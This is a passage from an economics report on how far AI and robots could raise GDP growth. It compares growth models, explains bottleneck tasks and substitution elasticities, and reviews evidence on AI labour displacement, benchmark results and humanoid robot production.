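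Most of that growth comes from investment. With the capital stock that the model starts from, full automation by itself would raise output by only about 31 percent. But it also raises the return on capital. An additional dollar of capital produces about 16 cents a year at the start, and 50 cents when machines no longer need workers. Households respond by investing 56 percent of all output, and the growth formula gives

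0.50 × 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.18

where 0.10 is depreciation. So the 18 percent depends on very productive machines and on a rate of saving far above anything in US history. It also depends on resources. When Korinek and Suh add something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops.

Wages fall in both AGI scenarios. Workers earn more than machines only while there are more machines for each automated task than people for each task that isn't automated. As automation spreads, machines have to cover more tasks and people crowd into fewer, until some people take work that machines could do. Wages then fall to what a machine would cost for the same work, about 64 percent below the starting wage. This happens before machines can do every task, and within about three years in the aggressive scenario. Wages can recover if automation slows. In another scenario, a burst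 of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do, and wages start rising again after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machines to make people scarce relative to them.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, also models the computing industry. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a world economy in which an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital. More computing allows AI to do a larger share of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each of those tasks. The additional output then pays for more computing.

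In this model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Explosive growth, meaning over 30 percent a year, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The paper also tests more cautious assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

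By default, the model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns users that the model's output is not its forecast. Potlogea and Ho conclude that rapid growth doesn't require anything close to full automation, and that economists who rule out such growth are too confident.

### Which assumptions produce the gap

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI also does 30 percent of the work that people do now, so the amount of automation can't explain why GATE's results are so much higher. The elasticity of substitution between tasks can't explain it either, because it is similar in the two models: 0.5 in one and about 0.6 in the other.

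| | Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | GATE, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI does | 30% by 2030 | all within 20 years | all, given enough computing |
| Physical work | AI does none | machines do it like any other | AI does it without robots |
| Investment | capital 56% higher than without AI by 2030 | 56% of output | about a fifth of world output on AI at once |
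| Displaced workers | search for jobs, often for long | move at once | move at once |
| Growth per year | 15% in 2030 | 18% after full automation | over 20% with 30% of tasks automated |

The gain in output depends heavily on the cost of AI labour. In the extreme scenario, a task done by AI still costs 45 percent of what it would have cost without AI. In GATE, digital workers can become so numerous that the tasks they do no longer limit output. Under GATE's production equation, automating 30 percent of tasks to that point would raise output by as much as 80 percent if the displaced workers moved to other tasks, but by only 43 percent if they stopped working, even before ordinary capital grew.

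Some evidence points to cheap AI labour. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page listing the group's research, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or to about a thirteenth of its previous level each year. But the other costs of handing a job to AI, such as preparing data and checking results, fall much more slowly.

GATE also leaves out the delay between capability and use. A task counts as automated when AI can do it, and the planner uses AI wherever that raises output. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, people use AI for only 60 percent of the work it could do. GATE also treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, acknowledges that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for some tasks.

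The biggest gap between GATE and reality is in investment. Optimal AI investment in the model was $25 trillion for 2025, almost a quarter of world output, whereas the five largest US technology firms' total capital spending was $381 billion. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know of obstacles missing from the model. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model assumes AI can do physical work without any spending on robots. But GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which would make growth faster.

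The slower model is probably the better guide for the years up to 2030, because it starts from firms' current use of AI and accounts for the time workers need to change jobs. Much faster growth remains possible later, when robots and further investment could relax the model's main limits.

### Has AI begun to replace workers?

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is close to the 3.8 percent that Korinek and colleagues treat as normal. But this does little to show which of the three scenarios is right, because they are almost identical until the end of 2027.

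Layoffs blamed on AI are also few. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, well over a million Americans, about 1.2 percent of those employed, became unemployed in an average month of the 2010s. Goldman's count could be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or too low, because many companies give no reason for layoffs.

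Goldman Sachs thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. For now, building data centres may employ more people than AI has put out of work.

Firms can replace workers with AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, without laying anyone off. This would affect beginners first, since they are looking for jobs. Carollo and colleagues found evidence that AI is affecting workers early in their careers and some narrow occupations, although the effects on the labour market as a whole are small and mixed. They expect most of the transition to come later. Korinek and colleagues note that studies of starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI have also produced conflicting results.

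People in firms already hand a good deal of work to AI. Epoch AI reports that one in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. About half of the conversations on Anthropic's Claude website look like automation, and the share rises to about three quarters when businesses connect Claude to their own software. But handing over a task is much easier than handing over a job, which also includes deciding what needs doing and noticing when something has gone wrong.

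Tests of whole projects come closer to measuring replacement. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

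If progress continues at close to this speed, AI will soon be able to do most freelance projects of this kind. A client who uses the best agent today would still get worse work than a professional's more than half the time, and would need to check every project to find the failures. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because each comes with written instructions and a clear end.

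Models did worse on a stricter test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded them by the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

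The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so a second AI model may not reliably replace a human reviewer. Epoch AI is one small organisation whose work is unusually demanding, and the models might do better in a call centre. But work that scores 82 percent still needs someone who can find and fix its faults. An employer can use AI to make that person faster, which is augmentation, but output then still depends on how many such people there are.

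## How far can unautomated tasks hold back the economy?

A hospital with free AI diagnosis still needs nurses, cleaners and surgeons. If AI makes some tasks almost free while others stay as costly as they are now, the costly ones, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks, limit how much the economy can produce. If AI spreads no faster than earlier forms of automation, weak links could keep GDP from doubling for about 30 years. Even with weak links, on common assumptions, GDP would double if AI made 30 to 40 percent of all work free and the displaced workers found other jobs.

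### Baumol's cost disease

A hypothetical town has 100 workers, half of them bookkeepers and half childminders, and the elasticity of substitution between the two services is 0.5. AI then makes each bookkeeper ten times as productive. People have little use for ten times as much bookkeeping, so its price falls and 26 of the 50 bookkeepers move into childcare. The town ends up with almost five times as much bookkeeping but only 52 percent more childcare.

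| Productivity of a bookkeeper | Share of workers and spending in childcare | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the start) | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 76% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 91% | 3.3 |
| unlimited | 100% | 4.0 |

The first tenfold improvement more than doubles output. All later improvements combined, however large, do not double it again, because by then most of the town's workers and money are in childcare, where productivity has not changed.

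The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and it became known as the cost disease. Childcare gets more expensive relative to bookkeeping, even though childminders work just as they did before, because their employers have to match the pay in other jobs. As spending moves towards services that improve slowly, the whole economy's growth falls towards theirs.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of US business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent as prices fell faster than use grew. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, by contrast, the AI sector's share of output rises from 3 percent to at least 8 percent. If tasks are complements, AI must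 keep taking over new tasks for this to happen, because getting cheaper at the old ones would shrink its share.

### How much work would have to become free?

Suppose that people do every task, that each task employs the same number of workers, and that the elasticity is again 0.5. Output is then

output = 1 / (average of 1/amount of each task)

A task that becomes free can be done in unlimited amounts, so its 1/amount drops to zero. If a share *s* of tasks becomes free, the average of 1/amount across all tasks falls to 1 − *s* of its old value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the amount of each of those tasks rises by the same factor, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)² in total. Doubling output requires 50 percent of tasks to become free if the displaced workers stay idle, but only 29 percent if they all move to the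 remaining tasks.

For any other elasticity *σ* below one, the exponent is *σ*/(1 − *σ*) when displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1 − *σ*) when they move.

| Elasticity of substitution | Free tasks needed to double output, workers idle | Free tasks needed, workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 16% |

Moving workers to unautomated tasks matters most when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, because extra workers on those scarce tasks are then especially valuable. As the elasticity approaches one, the share of tasks that must be automated to double GDP shrinks towards zero. If the elasticity were one, making a single task free would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think the true value is lower.

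The example leaves out capital, although machines already do much of the work. Jones and Tonetti include it in a similar calculation. They put labour's share of US income at about two thirds and suppose that AI does the cognitive half of that work for free. GDP then rises by about 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, and by 50 percent if it is 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones, in a later essay, calculates a gain of 19 percent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2.

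These small gains partly reflect the assumption that nothing else changes, so displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs, free cognitive work would raise GDP by 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and double it at 0.5. Even if all human work became free, output at an elasticity of 0.3 could rise by at most 60 percent unless firms also built more of the machines that do the rest of the work.

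The example is too optimistic in other ways, since AI work is never quite free and workers need time to change jobs. But people may find valuable things to do that are not on today's list of tasks.

### Measuring past automation

Weak links can also explain why automation has gone on for over a century without speeding up growth. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), machines take over more tasks each year. Automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer, which makes the workers' tasks less scarce. Bottlenecks can hold down growth in this model, but growth becomes explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

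Jones and Tonetti build on that model by letting machines get better at the tasks they already do, and try to measure how fast this happens. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential to each industry for decades and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

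The next step is to separate this shift from other sources of productivity. After an adjustment for labour's share of income, output per worker grew by 2.3 percent a year. Having the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points of that, with an elasticity of 0.3. This leaves −0.1 points for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do a given task. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines, with a capital share of 0.35, must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people:

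−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2

In this account, automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm makes the switch when a machine and a worker cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done. Jones and Tonetti now estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 depended on further automation, down from essentially all of it in an earlier draft.

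The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the explanation disappears. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which seems reasonable but hasn't been tested.

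### Slow and fast paths for AI

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future from 2020, assuming that automation also speeds up the invention of better machines. In the slow case, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in output per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady 2 percent growth. Output per person doubles in about 32 years instead of 35.

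The fast case assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the latest version, from the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), annual growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. Output per person doubles after about eleven years. Unless some essential tasks always need people, it becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the equations break down.

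US GDP per person has grown far less than 4.7 percent a year since 2020, so the dates in the fast case are already too early. If the acceleration began now and every industry improved like the computer industry, GDP would still take about a decade to double, roughly twice as long as Musk allowed.

The simulations also suggest that the speed of automation matters more than whether some tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti run each case three times: with 3 percent of tasks never automated, with all tasks eventually automated, and with the share of tasks left to humans shrinking towards zero without reaching it. In the slow case, the three versions look the same for the next 75 years.

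A calculation with their figures supports the same conclusion. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines' output became so plentiful that only those tasks limited production, GDP would rise by 26 percent without further automation. It would double if machines also took over a little more than a quarter of the tasks people still do and the workers moved to the rest. That would take 16 years if machines took over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and eight years at the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent. If people ended up with only 5 percent of tasks, GDP could be more than eight times as large as today. Machines' output is nowhere near that plentiful, so the real process would be slower.

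Past growth is evidence for the slow case. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included the spread of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without such inventions, and that AI could be the next one to sustain it. But none of the earlier technologies could do most kinds of thinking, so the record is weaker evidence about AI than its length suggests.

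### How reliable are the estimates of the elasticity?

No one has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues' review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3, Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include cases in which firms respond to high wages by automating tasks. The elasticity between the tasks themselves should therefore be lower, and Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. A later draft of their paper uses 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and Epoch AI's GATE model uses about 0.6.

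If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, output doubles when 43 percent of work becomes free, provided displaced workers move to other work. If they don't move, 94 percent has to become free. At an elasticity of 0.6, the shares are 24 and 37 percent. So how well displaced workers find new jobs matters at least as much as the elasticity.

The studies also measure how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices. If one step in making a product became a hundred times more expensive relative to the others, firms would try to redesign the product without it. Banks, for example, moved payments online instead of hiring more tellers. Such redesigns would make tasks easier to substitute in the long run than the estimates imply. But customers can't replace food or electricity with more software, however cheap it gets, so some weak links would remain.

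The blogger Bayesian Investor has a different objection, that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. He or she expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. This is a disagreement about the speed of automation, since the same equations produce rapid growth if robots arrive that early. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in GATE usually still surged within five years, even with much tighter bottlenecks. But GATE leaves out the need for robots, which may be the tightest bottleneck.

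### Does bottleneck work generate the data to automate it?

If AI learns from records of people at work, then the longer people keep doing a task, the more training data there is for it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this idea. In the model, each time someone performs a task, they generate data that make machines better at it, though each additional batch of data helps less.

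When tasks are complements, a growing economy needs more of the scarce tasks as well as more of what machines already do well. As workers do these scarce tasks, they generate data that accumulate until machines can do the tasks more cheaply. Machines eventually take over almost all tasks. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, because workers' own data train the machines that replace them. If firms can also keep adding capital, growth becomes explosive. Complementarity therefore slows growth at first but helps bring about full automation later.

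Automating the remaining tasks could still take a long time. Without additional capital, the share of tasks done by humans falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, and took 20 years to reach 10 percent, it would take another 20 to reach 5 percent and 40 more to reach 2.5 percent. Data about related tasks can speed this up, as when better coding also improves a model's general reasoning. But these spillovers may mostly benefit a core of data-rich industries, leaving the rest of the economy to automate more slowly.

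The model makes optimistic assumptions about data. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that it omits a term in the usual equations for how AI improves with data, the error that no amount of data removes. Without that term, productivity can grow without limit. Windfall Trust also notes that an industry sells custom training data, which suggests that ordinary work often doesn't produce what AI developers need. For example, a night nurse who calms a confused patient leaves only a line in a log, and a robot could learn little from it. Farboodi and colleagues expect cameras and other workplace recording to fill such gaps, but employees and patients may refuse to be filmed.

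### Are the remaining human tasks essential to growth?

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, every task is essential, so even a small one can eventually hold back everything else. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and literature, can stay fixed in amount without stopping growth elsewhere or becoming enormously expensive.

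This distinction means that some hard-to-automate tasks could hold back growth more than others. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks are helping an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. An economy could grow tenfold without more football matches, but probably not without more electricians.

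Restrepo concludes that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as the supply of computing. This assumes that enough computing can replicate any human work, including physical work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The result describes an end state, with no date for reaching it. Restrepo's figures suggest that computing could be a constraint for some time. The world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second according to a 2023 estimate, and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers were therefore equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains, far fewer than the number of workers in the United States. But AI may not need as much computing as a brain to do a person's job, and capacity has grown quickly since that estimate.

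### Land and energy

AI cannot create land, but a fixed supply of land probably wouldn't prevent a first doubling. Suppose land earned 5 percent of all income and everything else became unlimited. Output could then grow twentyfold if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else were 0.5, and 3.6-fold if it were 0.3. Even at 0.2, output could slightly more than double. Using land better, for instance by building taller, would raise these limits.

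Energy supply can grow, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario includes 1,000 gigawatts of data centres, roughly twice the average output of all US power stations today. Bayesian Investor, who expects few human bottlenecks after 2030, still expects energy to limit growth. Since higher energy prices encourage construction, energy is more likely to delay a doubling of GDP than to prevent it.

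### Licensed work and human contact

In many countries only a doctor may prescribe certain drugs and only a judge may pass sentence. The more human time such rules require, the more they hold back output. If a doctor only has to approve prescriptions that AI has prepared, one doctor can approve hundreds a day. But a rule that every class of 20 children must have a teacher ties the amount of schooling to the number of teachers. Legislators can change these rules, but the professions that benefit from them tend to defend them.

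Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, but this seems doubtful for some of it. A builder who has to wait two years for a court to settle a dispute over a site can't build there with cheap robots in the meantime. Faster growth would probably also bring more disputes and permit applications.

Radiology is a common example of a profession that AI has failed to replace. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of their tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks in a job, the others can become more valuable, which can raise pay.

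Some customers also prefer to deal with a person. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if machines were much better, and gives the example of parents choosing a doctor for a sick child. They probably wouldn't reject a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. But at a concert or in a conversation with a friendly waiter, the person is part of what the customer is buying. Such services hold back growth only if people spend an ever larger share of their income on them. If people are content with about as many concerts as they attend now, the rest of the economy can keep growing.

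### Physical work

Physical work is the largest potential weak link in the next decade. Many of the 38 percent of US workers outside the cognitive occupations build, repair, transport, cook or care for people. Most of this is bottleneck work in Restrepo's sense, because a larger economy needs more buildings, deliveries and maintenance. If AI did all cognitive work for free but no physical work, GDP would rise by 48 to 100 percent on the calculation above, but only if tens of millions of office workers took physical jobs.

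Machines have been slow to take over such work, even where the benefits are obvious. Jones points to self-driving cars. Several completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later self-driving cars still do only a small part of the driving. Driving was unusually well suited to automation because the market was huge, the task was fairly uniform and millions of vehicles could record data. The problems an electrician faces in an old house vary from wall to wall, and there are far fewer recordings of that work for a robot to learn from.

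## How fast could robots take over physical work?

Manufacturers made roughly 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Matching all the physical work that Americans do now would take something like 32 million, and most of today's models can't do a useful job. Even if they soon could, factories are unlikely to build enough of them to double GDP by 2031. A doubling later in the 2030s is easier to imagine, but it would require far more dexterous robots and years of very fast growth in production.

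### Why a doubling probably needs robots

The 38 percent of US workers outside the cognitive occupations are roughly 65 million of a workforce of about 170 million. Their share of wages is probably smaller than 38 percent, since office jobs pay more on average. But the 38 percent leaves out some physical work, because nurses and surgeons are counted in the cognitive group as professionals.

Without robots, even free cognitive work would at best just about double GDP, and only if nearly all office workers moved into physical jobs. Doubling GDP doesn't necessarily take twice as much physical work, because GDP can also grow through better goods, such as a more effective drug that is no harder to make. But people with twice the income would still want more housing, deliveries, restaurant meals and care.

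### Robots in use today

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China and about 6 percent in the United States. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth. Most of these machines repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car.

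Robots that work outside factories are spreading faster. The International Federation of Robotics' *IFR press releases* (2026) put sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24 percent. Nearly half of those robots move goods.

Humanoids are the fastest-growing robots, though from a tiny base, and nobody knows exactly how many have shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000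 units* (2026) reports that a second Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. The two highest counts come from groups that promote the industry, so 22,000 to 25,000 seems a safer guide.

Chinese companies made 95 percent of the humanoid robots in IDC's count (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). About 69 percent of the total went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centres that collect training data, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. Counterpoint's breakdown is similar, with 13 percent going to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, or about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*).

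TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) instead reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. That figure may include robots that companies rent out for performances or use to greet customers. Even the robots in factories are often still being tested. Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) reports that only about a tenth of humanoids were in real-world use in 2025, mostly in small tests.

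Global shipments of humanoid robots rose again in the third quarter of 2026, to more than 16,000, according to Counterpoint. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the increase.

### What can robots do reliably?

Robots work best where their surroundings are predictable or small errors don't matter. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best available robot of any shape on 14 tasks. They looked only at robots that act without a fixed script or a human controller. The table gives some of their ratings from February 2026.

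| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, near human speed |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers, in small zones |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
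| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | Parts of the job only |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits in the lab | No robot has tried the whole task |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Fragments only |

A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass, which is one reason delivery robots are ahead of robot cooks. The bigger obstacle is handling objects and places that were not in the training data, which roboticists call transfer. Most demonstrations don't test it. Transfer matters less in a warehouse, which the owner can arrange to suit the robot, than on a construction site, which changes every day.

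Progress has been fast. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 everyday challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But its robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts, as Rivière and Denain point out, and the company had collected task-specific training data for most of the challenges.

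*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a more recent test that did measure transfer. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The trials included making beds and folding towels, and only a fully completed task counted. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 percent. The 56 percent is impressive next to the 12 percent of real household tasks that robots completed according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but the two results aren't directly comparable because Figure chose its own tasks.

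Robots still struggle to use hands with several fingers. In tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a robot with a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded in 89.6 percent of precise insertions. With a five-fingered hand, the success rate was 40 percent for a ziplock bag and 36 percent for a task that involved screwing in an object, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

Long jobs are harder still, because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* notes that the two challenges Holson calls long in his second set, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, each take a person no more than five minutes. Rewiring a house takes an electrician hundreds of steps, and some mistakes would be dangerous.

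### How fast could factories build robots?

Suppose robots overcame these problems and could do most manual work. Companies would still have to manufacture each one, whereas they can copy software instantly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long manufacturing them would take, starting from the growth of production between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
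|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, since companies buy them to inspect sites and guard buildings.

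Robots that could replace workers would create far more demand than that. To see how industry responds to such a shock, the two researchers looked at wartime production. US output of fighter planes was growing by 25 percent a year before the country entered the Second World War in earnest, and nearly tripled each year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. But governments could order car makers to build tanks, and even with wartime urgency, creating a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

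The first delay is building factories. In China, this usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine if the company is in a hurry. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Staffing them would be comparatively easy, since they would need at most about 120,000 workers.

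The second delay comes from precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer turns that into the slow, strong movement that a knee or shoulder needs. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six of the type that carries heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Current supply of a second type would also be enough for 500,000. Both calculations assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, though industrial arms use them too.

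Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful. Reducer makers can expand production because they don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories. Under existing plans, output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. With a large demand shock, it could grow 10- to 30-fold.

However, the limit of 500,000 applies to robots with fairly simple hands. Each hand of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motor units that move its joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the limit to about 170,000. The robots best suited to skilled work would therefore be the hardest to build in large numbers. But many jobs don't need legs or fingers. A pair of arms on wheels needs fewer scarce parts and may be good enough for a warehouse.

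If capable robots arrived at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Market forecasters, who don't assume such a breakthrough, expect much less. In April 2026 IDC (2026) forecast shipments of 510,000 in 2030, and by September it had raised this to more than 750,000.

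### A worked example

Suppose factories build 500,000 humanoids in the first year, all for the United States, and each replaces two workers. The robots then do the work of one million people, or about 0.6 percent of the US workforce. The next table shows what happens if production doubles every year and no robots wear out.

| Year | Robots built | Robots in use | Workers' labour added | Share of US workforce |
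|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 1 million | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 3 million | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2 million | 3.5 million | 7 million | 4.1% |
| 4 | 4 million | 7.5 million | 15 million | 8.8% |
| 5 | 8 million | 15.5 million | 31 million | 18% |
| 6 | 16 million | 31.5 million | 63 million | 37% |

Robots pass a tenth of the workforce early in the fifth year. A tenth more labour would raise GDP by about 6 percent, or by 10 percent once other capital had also grown by a tenth. After six years, robots do about as much work as all of today's physical workers. If AI also did as much work by then as everyone in cognitive occupations, the country would have twice as much labour as now, and GDP would double once other capital had doubled too.

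Humanoid production hasn't yet reached the level in the table's first year. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production doubled every year, it would pass 500,000 in about 2030, and the table's sixth year would fall in about 2035. If production kept growing at its recent pace, the first year could come in 2028.

Each robot might also replace far fewer than two workers. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works as many hours as three and a half people with 40-hour weeks, so it has to work at almost 60 percent of human speed to replace two of them. A commercial robot that folds napkins reaches 60 percent, but robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain. At those speeds, a robot replaces about 0.35 to 1.2 workers.

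The United States also wouldn't get every robot. If it got 6 percent of them, its current share of new industrial robots, the robots would take about eight years instead of four to reach a tenth of the workforce.

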